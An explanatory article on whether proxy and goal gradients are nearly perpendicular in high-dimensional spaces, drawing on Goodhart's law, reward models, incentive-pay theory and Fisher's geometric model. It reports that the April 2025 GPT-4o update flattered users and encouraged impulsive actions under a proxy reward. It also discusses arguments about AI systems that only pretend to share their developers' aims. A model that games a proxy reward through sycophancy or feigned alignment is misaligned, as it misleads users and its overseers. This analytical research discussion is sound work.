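# Near-orthogonality of proxy and goal gradients in high-dimensional action spaces

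## What does the argument say?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and AI developers use the output of a trained scoring model as a proxy for the quality of a chatbot's answers. Near-orthogonality of proxy and goal gradients is the hypothesis that, when there are very many ways to act, the changes that raise a proxy fastest have almost nothing in common with the changes that would raise the goal fastest. A function's gradient points in the direction in which the function rises fastest, and orthogonal means perpendicular. The argument is that two directions picked at random in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so most of the movement that an optimizer makes to raise the proxy should neither raise nor lower the goal.

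The hypothesis is part of a wider discussion of what goes wrong when people optimize proxies. That discussion usually starts from Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Goals, proxies and learned proxies

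*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the goal as a function G that assigns a number to every possible state of a system. The person in charge does not know enough to act on G, and instead acts on a proxy P, which also assigns a number to every state.

In a school, G might be how much the pupils understand and P their average test score. The psychologist Donald Campbell described this case in 1976, in a passage quoted by the NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose their value once teaching aims at scores. The centre also gives the example of hospitals that try hard to keep patients alive for 31 days after an operation because Medicare, the American public health insurer, measures survival at 30 days.

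Unlike a school test, which somebody designs, a learned proxy is adjusted by its developers until its values match or correlate with the goal on a set of examples. The standard case is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements about which answers are better and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

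The fitting step usually relies on an assumption about how people choose. If the reward model gives two answers to the same question the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because these chances depend only on the difference between scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one. The trained model is a function P that scores any answer, including answers unlike any the human judges saw. If G is how well the answers serve the chatbot's users, then P is at best correlated with G, as Lambert puts it, even when the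 reward model's training goes nearly perfectly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a change of proxy affected a widely used chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Most internal evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

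### The first-order rule

The action space is the set of things the optimizer can vary, written as a vector *a* with *d* coordinates. For a school, the coordinates could be the weekly hours spent on each classroom activity. For a language model, they are usually its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. The value of the proxy for a given set of weights is then the average score of the answers the model writes with those weights.

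The gradient of P at the current point, written ∇P, is the list of P's rates of change along each of the *d* coordinates. Among all small steps of the same length, the step along ∇P raises P the most. The goal has a gradient too, ∇G, although nobody can compute it. The angle θ between the two has the cosine

cos θ = (∇G · ∇P) / (‖∇G‖ ‖∇P‖),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, and the double bars stand for length. The cosine is 1 if the gradients are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if the angle between them is wider than a right angle.

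A small step δ changes the goal by approximately ∇G · δ, because over a short distance any smooth function behaves like a straight slope. An optimizer that follows the proxy takes a step of some length *r* along ∇P, so δ = r ∇P / ‖∇P‖. Substituting this gives the first-order rule:

change in G ≈ r ‖∇G‖ cos θ.

The gain is the step length r times the goal's steepness ‖∇G‖ times the cosine. A step of the same length along the goal's gradient would gain r‖∇G‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the best available improvement that following the proxy achieves.

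Some invented numbers for the school make this concrete. Suppose one extra weekly hour of each activity has these effects, in points:

| Activity | Test score (P) | Understanding (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the material | +2 | +3 |
| Practice on past papers | +4 | 0 |
| Exam technique | +4 | 0 |
| Laboratory work | 0 | +4 |

The proxy's gradient is (2, 4, 4, 0), with length 6. The goal's gradient is (3, 0, 0, 4), with length 5. Their product is 6, so the cosine is 6/30, or 0.2. A step of length one along the proxy's gradient adds 20 minutes of explanation, 40 minutes of past papers and 40 minutes of exam technique. Scores go up by 6 points and understanding by 1. A step of length one along the goal's gradient would add 36 minutes of explanation and 48 minutes of laboratory work, and would raise understanding by 5 points and scores by only 1.2. (The length of a step is the square root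 of the sum of the squared changes, which is why the two steps use different total hours.)

The school's step is the sum of two parts. One runs along the goal's gradient and has length 0.2. The other is perpendicular to the gradient, has length 0.98, and does not improve understanding.

Some activities raise scores without teaching anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who simply changes the grades. If the school adds a hundred such activities, each raising scores as much as an hour of past papers does, the cosine falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. But if the hundred new activities each raise both scores and understanding by 4 points, the cosine rises to 0.98. So a large number of dimensions does not make the angle wide by itself. The argument also needs an assumption about the relative directions of the two gradients.

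### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The action space has very many dimensions.
2. The proxy's gradient lies at random relative to the goal's gradient: it is no more likely to lean towards the goal's gradient than in any other direction.
3. In a space of very many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction.
4. The optimizer moves along the proxy's gradient.

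Nearly the whole length of a typical step therefore lies in directions that, to first order, leave the goal unchanged.

The first premise is easy to accept for a model with billions of weights, at least if every weight is counted. The third is a theorem. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions is typically about 1/√*d* in size, or one in a thousand when *d* is a million. The fourth, that the optimizer follows the proxy's gradient, is an idealization. Developers estimate the gradient from a sample of answers, and according to Lambert most of them also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The result is a noisy, restrained version of steepest ascent, but it is close enough for the argument to partly apply.

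The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, the random placement. Treating the direction of the proxy's gradient as random is natural for someone who knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the goal, and so has no reason to expect one direction over another, but people rarely choose proxies in that state. A school uses tests because pupils who understand the material tend to do better on them, and in the table above, explanation raises both columns. Shared causes like this tilt the proxy's gradient towards the goal's. In a space with a million dimensions, even a slight tilt, such as a cosine of 0.05, is about fifty times what chance would typically produce.

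If all four premises are true, optimizing the proxy should barely change the goal, which is not enough to show harm. Movement perpendicular to the goal's gradient leaves the goal unchanged to first order, and a random direction is as likely to lean slightly towards that gradient as slightly away from it. The proxy would oppose the goal only if the cosine between their gradients were clearly negative. Showing harm therefore requires a further premise. For example, the perpendicular movement might use up resources that the goal needs, or it might carry the system into a region where the slopes are different, since the first-order approximation holds only for short steps.

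The GPT-4o episode is weak evidence for near-orthogonality. If the gradients had been perpendicular, the chatbot's scores would have risen while its usefulness stayed about the same. Instead, the chatbot got worse, and OpenAI points to user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, as a cause. That looks more like a proxy consistently biased in an unwanted direction than one pointing in a random direction.

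Near-orthogonality also differs from Goodhart's law, though the two often appear together. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy under optimization. Near-orthogonality describes the gradients of the proxy and the goal at a single point, possibly before any optimization has taken place. A proxy could have a cosine close to 1 at the start and fail later, which would be a Goodhart effect without near-orthogonality. It could also have a cosine near 0 from the first step onwards. Over-optimization, in which the goal improves for a while and then gets worse as the proxy keeps rising, requires the relationship to change, so a fixed small cosine cannot produce it.

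### The argument among alignment researchers

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, usually mention the argument in passing. One clear statement of it comes from an online discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The agent's expected total reward is a linear function of those frequencies, so every reward function has one fixed direction, and the angle between a proxy reward and the true one is well defined.

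A commenter remarked that over-optimization should be the general case in this picture, because two reward functions chosen uniformly at random are vectors in a high-dimensional space and will be nearly perpendicular, but called the uniform random choice "an extremely dubious assumption". The commenter was almost certainly Alexander Turner. The commenter mentioned having proved theorems about power-seeking during a PhD by studying the distribution of states that an agent visits, as Turner did in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

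The commenter concludes that over-optimization occurs, but the four premises imply only wasted movement. The missing step comes from the study, where limits on what the agent can do bend the path of steepest ascent and can turn it against the true reward. The commenter also doubted that the reinforcement learning used to train language models resembles direct ascent in the study's space of frequencies. This is a doubt about premise 4, that the optimizer follows the proxy's gradient, at least in the space where the study measures its angles.

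The doubt about randomness is the more serious one, and it is strongest for learned proxies. Developers fit a reward model to a large collection of human choices so that its scores rise where people's judgements rise. If that works, the reward model's gradient should point partly in the same direction as the goal's, and the theorem about random directions would not apply to it.

This reply has a gap, however, because fitting constrains the proxy's values on the examples in the data, while the first-order rule depends on its slopes in every direction the optimizer can move. Turner opens the dissertation by imagining a future in which AI agents have learned objectives that correlate with task reward on the training distribution but not particularly with human interests. A reward model might have a similar defect if it matches its judges' preferences among the answers they compared but its slopes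 elsewhere are close to arbitrary. It is therefore unclear whether fitting a proxy to the goal makes premise 2 false in general or only in the few directions that the data happen to cover.

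## How close to perpendicular are two random directions, and when is a direction random?

A random direction in *d* dimensions is a vector of length one that is equally likely to point any way. If u and v are two such vectors, chosen independently, the cosine of the angle between them is u · v, because both have length one.

Rotating u and v together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can assume v points along the first axis. The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square, including the squared cosine u₁², has mean 1/d. The cosine's typical size, the square root of that mean, is therefore 1/√d.

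Large exceptions are very rare. A graduate textbook, Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, proves that the chance of a cosine above any threshold t shrinks exponentially with d. Vershynin states the result for positive cosines, and a slightly sharper estimate in the same proof covers both signs:

P(|cos θ| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2).

The bound has the shape of a bell curve's tail because each coordinate of a random direction behaves like a draw from the standard bell curve divided by √d. One way to produce a random direction is to draw *d* independent numbers from that curve and divide each by the length of the vector they form, and that length is nearly always close to √d.

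| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Typical gap from a right angle | Size that at least 99 cosines in 100 stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 35° | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.57° | 0.033 |
| 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.15° | 0.0084 |

The last row is the space of 224 × 224 pixel colour images, with three numbers per pixel. The values in the right-hand column come from the tail bound, except the 0.99 for three dimensions, which comes from the exact distribution because the bound is too loose to be useful there.

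*Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* (2023) illustrates this with a globe. If v points to the north pole, the directions perpendicular to it point to the equator, and in high dimensions nearly all of the globe's surface lies close to the equator.

Drawing many random proxies and keeping the best one would not help a designer much. In 10,000 dimensions, the best of a million random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with the goal's gradient. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) explains that a space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but far more if their cosines only have to be close to 0. By the tail bound, ten billion random directions in 10,000 dimensions have less than a 2 percent chance of including a pair with a cosine above 0.1 in size. The survey adds that language models seem to store certain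 concepts as nearly perpendicular directions. Those directions come from training, so a small cosine alone does not show that two directions are random.

### Effective dimension

The calculation so far treats all directions alike. Real gradients might vary almost entirely along a few directions, in which case the number of coordinates overstates the number of dimensions that matter.

Suppose that the two gradients are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its trace, trΣ, is the sum of its diagonal entries and equals the total variance. Vershynin shows that the squared length of such a vector averages trΣ, and that the squared dot product of two independent ones averages tr(Σ²). Dividing gives

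mean of cos²θ ≈ tr(Σ²) / (trΣ)².

If all *d* directions have the same variance, the right-hand side is 1/d, as before. Its reciprocal, (trΣ)² / tr(Σ²), is therefore a natural definition of effective dimension, the number of directions of equal variance that would produce the same typical cosine.

If ten of 10,000 coordinates have variance 1 and the other 9,990 have variance one millionth, the trace of the covariance matrix is about 10.01 and the trace of its square is almost exactly 10, so the effective dimension is about 10. The typical cosine between two random directions is then 0.32, compared with 0.01 for directions spread evenly over all 10,000 dimensions. According to Vershynin, a few directions often carry most of the variation in real data, and the rest are noise.

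The formula can be inaccurate when a single direction dominates the variance, because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. If one direction has 32 percent of the variance and the other 9,999 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is again 10, but the typical cosine is about 0.23.

A low effective dimension aligns the gradients more closely only if the goal's gradient lies in the few directions that hold most of the proxy gradient's variance. For a fixed goal direction v, the mean squared cosine is roughly the proxy gradient's variance along v divided by its total variance. In the example with ten large variances, a goal that depends on one of those ten coordinates has a typical cosine of 0.32 with the proxy. For a goal that depends on one of the other 9,990, it is about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth of what chance would give in the full space.

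Even when the goal shares the important directions, the designer gains less than the larger cosine suggests, because the average cosine is still zero. A Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric, so a proxy drawn from it is as likely to have a cosine of −0.3 as of 0.3. Low effective dimension therefore increases both the potential gain and the potential harm from following the proxy.

### Shared signs

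A common tendency in the two gradients does shift the average. Suppose that every entry of both vectors is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The product of two such numbers averages 1/4, and the square of one averages 1/3. Over *d* coordinates the dot product is therefore about d/4, while each vector has a squared length of about d/3. The cosine is close to

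(d/4) / (d/3) = 3/4,

an angle of about 41 degrees. In 10,000 dimensions the cosine typically falls within about 0.003 of that value. Adding dimensions makes it settle more tightly on 3/4 and never brings it nearer to 0.

The two vectors are independent and share only the property that all their entries are positive. The shared signs matter more than the exact shape of the distribution. If the vectors are instead uniform over the part of the sphere where every coordinate is positive, the cosine approaches 2/π, or about 0.64.

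The effective-dimension formula gives the same answer if Σ also includes the mean's contribution, as in Vershynin's version of the matrix. For entries between 0 and 1, the effective dimension is then 16/9 in any high-dimensional space, because nearly all the vectors' agreement comes from the one direction in which all coordinates increase together.

Gradients share signs when the same changes tend to help or hurt both functions. For example, explaining the material raises both the school's test scores and its pupils' understanding, and a chatbot that starts producing gibberish becomes less useful and gets a lower score from its reward model. Even a weak tendency can raise the cosine far above chance. If every entry of both gradients is either +1 or −1, the cosine is the fraction of coordinates on which they agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. With a million coordinates, chance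 typically moves the agreement about 0.05 percentage points away from 50 percent, which gives a cosine of about ±0.001. Agreement on 52.5 percent would be hard to notice in any small group of coordinates, yet it gives a cosine of 0.05.

### What would make a proxy's direction random?

People who treat a proxy's direction as random might be making a claim about how proxies are produced or describing their own ignorance. The first would mean that the committees, markets, training runs or other processes that produce proxies yield gradients that point in every direction equally often relative to the goal's gradient. Researchers could test this by collecting proxies for goals they can measure and computing the angles between the proxy and goal gradients. If people are instead describing their ignorance, then under the principle of indifference they would spread their belief evenly over the sphere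 of directions, because they have no reason to favour one direction over another.

Indifference doesn't settle what "random" means, because probability can be spread evenly over different quantities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are random points on the circumference, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is random within the disc. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning without some knowledge of how the sampling works. The same problem arises with gradients. In 10,000 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is 0.01 if the directions are spread evenly over the sphere, but 0.75 if their entries are spread evenly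 between 0 and 1.

The uniform distribution is the only one on the sphere that stays the same under every rotation, but there is little reason to expect the choices of people who write a school's tests to have this symmetry. A rotation turns an hour of laboratory work into a blend of laboratory work, past papers and exam technique, and test writers have definite ideas about which activities should raise scores.

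Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the principle. They dispute the claim that training will probably produce AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims, because more of the possible goals lead to pretending than to sincerity. They argue that the same reasoning implies that neural networks will memorize their training examples and fail on everything else. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the other sums wrong, yet networks trained this way do generalize to new sums.

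Belrose and Pope report that other researchers deliberately produced bad solutions by training networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. These networks often lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. So training can be unlikely to end at a bad solution even when bad solutions are numerous and nearby.

The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others, but Belrose and Pope do not think this restriction makes the principle sound. For a learned proxy, the explanatory variables are the data, the human judges and the fitting method, and the gradient's direction results from them. So even Huemer's version would not justify starting from the assumption that all directions are equally likely.

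### Aiming and counting

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of superhuman AI. MacAskill noted that most directions in which a person can fire a gun miss the target, but that this is little evidence of how likely someone who is aiming is to hit it. The objection is only to inferring what goals an AI will have from what most possible goals are like. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill still calls the risk of an AI takeover high, though not extremely high.

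Applied to proxies, the objection is a strong one, since fitting a reward model to human judgements is a form of aiming. But the number of dimensions affects how accurate the aim has to be. Suppose that the goal's gradient has length one, and that the proxy's gradient equals it plus an independent random error of typical size 0.01 in every coordinate. The combined error has length 0.01√d and is nearly perpendicular to the goal's gradient, so the cosine is about

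1 / √(1 + 0.0001d).

The cosine is 0.995 in 100 dimensions, 0.71 in 10,000 and 0.10 in a million. This decline depends on the goal's gradient staying the same length as coordinates are added, which would happen if the new coordinates were ways of acting that hardly affect the goal. If the new coordinates matter to the goal as much as the old ones and the errors do not grow, the cosine stays steady.

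Defenders of counting can reply without treating all solutions as equally likely. Many different solutions achieve low loss, meaning little error on the training data. The defenders weight each of these by a realistic prior, meaning how readily training would arrive at it, and still expect the solutions that generalize wrongly to outweigh the right ones. *Why neural networks generalise* gives a deliberately crude model of such a prior. In this model, training starts from random weights, and the chance that it ends at a particular optimal solution equals that solution's probability under the starting distribution, given that the result is optimal.

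A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* considers an enormous network with random weights. Some settings of the weights would make it superintelligent, and the commenter expects only a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly to humans. The post's author grants that this is a more reasonable starting point, but replies that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and yet evolution produces legs without much difficulty. How likely a rare outcome is depends on how strongly the selection process favours it. Neither side has calculated this for AI goals, so a count weighted by the strength of selection is still a conjecture.

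Both arguments also apply to gradients if the possible solutions are reward models that fit the same human judgements equally well. The question is then whether training favours reward models whose gradients are close to the goal's gradient.

Another version of the reply does not rely on counting. According to a comment in *IABIED book review core arguments and counterarguments*, some solutions that generalize in unwanted ways achieve lower training loss than the intended one. A reward model fitted to judges who enjoy flattery could be an example, because scoring flattery highly would predict their choices better than scoring usefulness alone. This is a serious worry about learned proxies, but it involves a consistent bias, as the GPT-4o episode did, so it does not support near-orthogonality.

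Treating a gradient's direction as random is easier to justify when training leaves parts of the gradient at their random starting values, because a known process set the direction of those parts independently of the goal.

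## What does the goal lose when the cosine is small?

Optimizing a proxy with a small cosine can hurt the goal in two ways. One is waste, where the optimizer puts effort into changes that don't improve the goal, so the goal ends up lower than it could have been. The other is harm, where those changes push the goal below its starting value. The first-order rule by itself accounts only for waste.

### The squared cosine

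In an economic model of incentive pay, the loss from a small cosine can be calculated exactly. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent who divides effort among many tasks, with the effort on each task listed in a vector *a*. The principal values g · a, but pay can depend only on a measure p · a, so g is the gradient of the goal and p is the gradient of the proxy. Effort costs the agent ½‖a‖², so it is equally costly on every task. Feltham and Xie analysed this model in 1994, and in papers from 2000 and 2002 George Baker proposed the cosine between g and p as a measure of their alignment. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives the loss for a given angle between them.

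Suppose the principal pays a bonus of *s* for each point of the measure. The agent chooses *a* to make s(p · a) − ½‖a‖² as large as possible, which gives a = sp. The agent's effort therefore runs along the proxy's gradient, and the size of the bonus determines how far it goes. The surplus, meaning the value to the principal minus the cost of the effort, is

s(g · p) − ½s²‖p‖².

The best bonus is (g · p)/‖p‖², and it yields a surplus of (g · p)²/(2‖p‖²). If the principal could pay for g · a directly, the surplus would be ½‖g‖². Dividing the first by the second gives

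(g · p)² / (‖g‖² ‖p‖²) = cos²θ.

In the school example, where the cosine is 0.2, the best bonus is 1/6 per test point. Teachers again respond with a step of length one, which raises understanding by 1 point at an effort cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5. If the school could pay for understanding directly, teachers would add three hours of explanation and four of laboratory work, which would raise understanding by 25 points at an effort cost of 12.5, for a surplus of 12.5. Paying for test scores therefore yields only 4 percent of the surplus from paying for understanding, which is the square of the cosine, 0.2².

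The cosine appears only once in the first-order rule because that rule fixes the length of the step. Here the principal also chooses the length, and a poorly aligned measure justifies only a small bonus. With a cosine of 0.2, each unit of effort is a fifth as productive as under a perfectly aligned measure, so it is worth buying only a fifth as much effort.

A cosine of 0.1 therefore yields 1 percent of the best surplus, and a cosine of 0.01 yields 0.01 percent. The squared cosine of a random direction averages 1/*d*, so a randomly chosen measure of a million tasks would yield a millionth of the best surplus on average, the same as paying for a single task chosen at random.

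Even these figures are optimistic, because the principal has to know g · p to set the right bonus, and a principal who has to guess at the goal is unlikely to know it. If the school set the bonus at 5/6, teachers would work as hard as if it were paying for understanding, but understanding would rise by only 5 points at a cost of 12.5, for a surplus of −7.5. Budde shows that random variation in the measure lowers the surplus further if the agent dislikes risk, and that the simple cosine applies only when all tasks are equally costly.

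*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) reports that Baker used the angle to explain why a school system might test its pupils without paying teachers based on the results. It adds that teachers might teach to the test anyway, since good scores can bring later raises or better classes. An employer who knows that a measure is poor therefore can't always keep people from working hard on it.

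### When a long step does harm

In the pay model, too large a bonus causes a loss because effort is costly. A goal can also have this shape by itself, if there is a best state of the system and the goal gets worse with distance from it. Suppose that

G = −½ × (distance to the optimum)²,

and that the optimizer starts at distance *z*. The goal's gradient then points straight at the optimum and has length z. If the optimizer moves a distance *r* in a straight line whose cosine with that gradient is *c*, its squared distance from the optimum becomes z² − 2czr + r². Therefore

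change in G = czr − r²/2.

The term czr is the gain from the first-order rule, and r²/2 is a penalty from the goal's curvature, which is the same in every direction. The penalty is negligible for a short step but grows with the square of the distance. The goal peaks at r = cz, where it has gained c²z²/2, and falls below its starting value beyond r = 2cz.

For an optimizer that starts 10 units from the optimum, G is −50 at first and the largest possible gain is 50:

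| Cosine | Step at which G peaks | Gain at the peak | Step beyond which G is below its starting value | Change in G after a step of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 20 | +50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −40 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.2 | −49 |

The gain at the peak is again c² of the best possible gain, because the algebra is the same as in the pay model. When c is small, an optimizer that stops at the peak misses most of the possible gain but does no harm. If c is 0.1 and the optimizer instead travels as far as the optimum was from its starting point, the shortfall grows from 50 to 90.

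The proxy's direction stays the same along this path, but the goal's gradient turns. The two are perpendicular at r = cz, and moving further in the proxy's direction leads away from the optimum, so a small positive cosine can end in over-optimization.

In a million dimensions, random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in size. If the cosine is positive, G peaks after a step one thousandth as long as the distance to the optimum. Half of all random directions have a negative cosine, and moving along them lowers G from the start. Averaged over all directions, a step of length *r* lowers G by r²/2, so following a random proxy does harm on average if the goal has this curvature.

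However, equal curvature in every direction is a strong assumption. Most changes might have no effect on the goal, however large they are. If the goal curves in only 1 percent of the directions, a typical random step incurs 1 percent of the penalty it would under equal curvature, and sideways movement in the other directions is wasted but does no harm.

### Fisher's geometric model

Evolutionary biologists have studied the same geometry since Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1930. In his model, an organism has *n* traits and is fittest at one combination of them. A mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction, because one mutation can affect many traits at once. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* notes that Fisher asked how likely a mutation of a given size is to help, and left aside how often mutations of each size occur.

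With G as above, a step helps if czr is greater than r²/2, which means that *c* must exceed r/(2z). The cosine of a random direction is distributed approximately as a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that the step helps is therefore about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. Very small steps help about half the time. A step one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum helps 31 percent of the time with 100 traits, 0.6 percent of the time with 2,500, and about three times in ten million with 10,000. In *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, which builds on Fisher's model, the average effect of such a mutation is −r²/2, the same as the average loss from a random proxy.

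According to *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015), Fisher developed his geometric model to support the view that adaptation relies on small mutations. But Motoo Kimura later pointed out that populations often lose slightly beneficial mutations by chance, so medium-sized ones may contribute more. In *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (1999), Orr reviewed experiments and concluded that adaptation often involves a modest number of factors with large effects and a greater number with small effects.

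The dependence on the number of traits has held up better. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that later theory confirmed that organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, a "cost of complexity". However, more complex organisms take smaller steps towards a fixed optimum but larger ones when the optimum keeps moving.

The curvature has some experimental support. In the formula, the same step brings less benefit as z shrinks, so a beneficial mutation should help an organism less if it is already well adapted. Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus*, tested predictions from Fisher's model on 108 strains of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans*, each carrying a beneficial mutation, and found diminishing returns of this kind. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations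 varies phylogenetically across animals* notes that in the model every mutation at the optimum is neutral or harmful.

Evolution can tolerate a low success rate because natural selection acts on fitness, which is the goal in this model, and tends to remove harmful mutations. But an optimizer that follows a proxy keeps any step that raises the proxy, even if it lowers the goal.

### Shared resources and trade-offs

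Following the proxy can harm the goal even when the goal has no single best point. In the school example, both functions are linear, and the step of length one along the proxy's gradient adds 100 minutes of activities. If the school week can't grow, the school has to cut 100 minutes of something else, and laboratory work is an obvious candidate because cutting it doesn't lower test scores. Understanding then gains 1 point from the extra explanation and loses 6.7 points from the missing laboratory work. The cosine between the full change in the timetable and the goal's gradient is −0.58, although the cosine between the proxy's gradient and the goal's gradient is 0.2.

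Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a general model of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world has L attributes, all of which people value, and a resource limit prevents all of them from being high at once. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

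Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and no attribute can go below zero. The total is then 16. As the optimizer shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

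If the proxy is the plain sum of its two attributes, its gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with the goal's, far from perpendicular. Under a shared limit, then, optimizing even a well-aligned proxy can reduce the goal. The risk is greater with a nearly perpendicular proxy, because almost everything it rewards uses resources without helping the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be unlimited. Their condition is roughly that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state stays within the resource limit and the goal stays above some fixed level. If this holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal below any given level.

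The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this theorem doesn't quite explain why proxies fail. The omitted attributes might not be able to fall far enough to do damage. The theorem's condition also excludes every goal with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for such goals too.

Neth illustrates the first objection with two features, x and y, whose sum is the goal. Neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The proxy is x alone, so maximizing it always ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Maximizing it from (2, 2) raises the goal from 4 to 4.25, but maximizing it from (3, 3) lowers the goal from 6 to 4.25. The cosine between the proxy and goal gradients is 0.71 in both cases.

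Neth replaces the condition with one about the starting point, called Actual Balance. Some omitted feature must be above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the start. If both hold, maximizing the proxy ends in a loss. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition and the start at (2, 2) does not. Neth finds the condition plausible for a world that is already somewhat well-rounded, but notes that the result concerns only the long run. It does not show how soon the goal begins to fall.

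In the example that starts at (3, 3), an optimizer that follows the proxy's gradient first uses spare resources to raise x to about 3.6 while leaving y unchanged. The goal rises to about 6.6. Once the spare resources run out, each further increase in x requires a decrease in y that takes more from the goal than the increase adds, so the goal falls.

The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* argues that the main condition for harm is that people have already made every improvement that has no downside. Its example is a nail factory whose managers use the number of nails as a proxy for their economic value. If the factory's mould has a random shape, it is as likely to be too big as too small. A factory that makes giant, useless nails can shrink the mould and produce more nails and better ones. Once no such improvements remain, the factory is at a Pareto frontier, where gaining on one measure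 means losing on another, so pushing for more nails necessarily makes them worse in some other way.

The essay predicts that most real systems start near such a frontier, since hardly anyone objects to an improvement with no downside. This is reasonable for a competitive business but harder to defend for a half-trained neural network, and the essay offers no measurements. Even at the frontier, the harm need not be immediate. A factory run by perfectionists might be making too few nails, so pushing for more would help for a while.

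Far from any frontier, a weak proxy does little damage. Slack remains to be used up, the side effects of raising the proxy are as likely to be good as bad, and the curvature penalty is small compared with the distance still to go. The essay also quotes John Maxwell's remark that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, maximizing it is still the best policy. A comment on the essay explains that this can mislead people, because a proxy looks good when it tracks the goal in the region with slack, but problems begin at the boundary.

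### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

Most optimizers take many short steps, so the damage also depends on whether the sideways parts of those steps point the same way. Suppose the goal's gradient is constant, and each step has length one and a cosine of 0.01 with it. After T steps, the progress along the gradient is 0.01T. The combined length of the sideways parts is about T if every step repeats the same error, but only about √T if the sideways parts are independent, because they then partly cancel.

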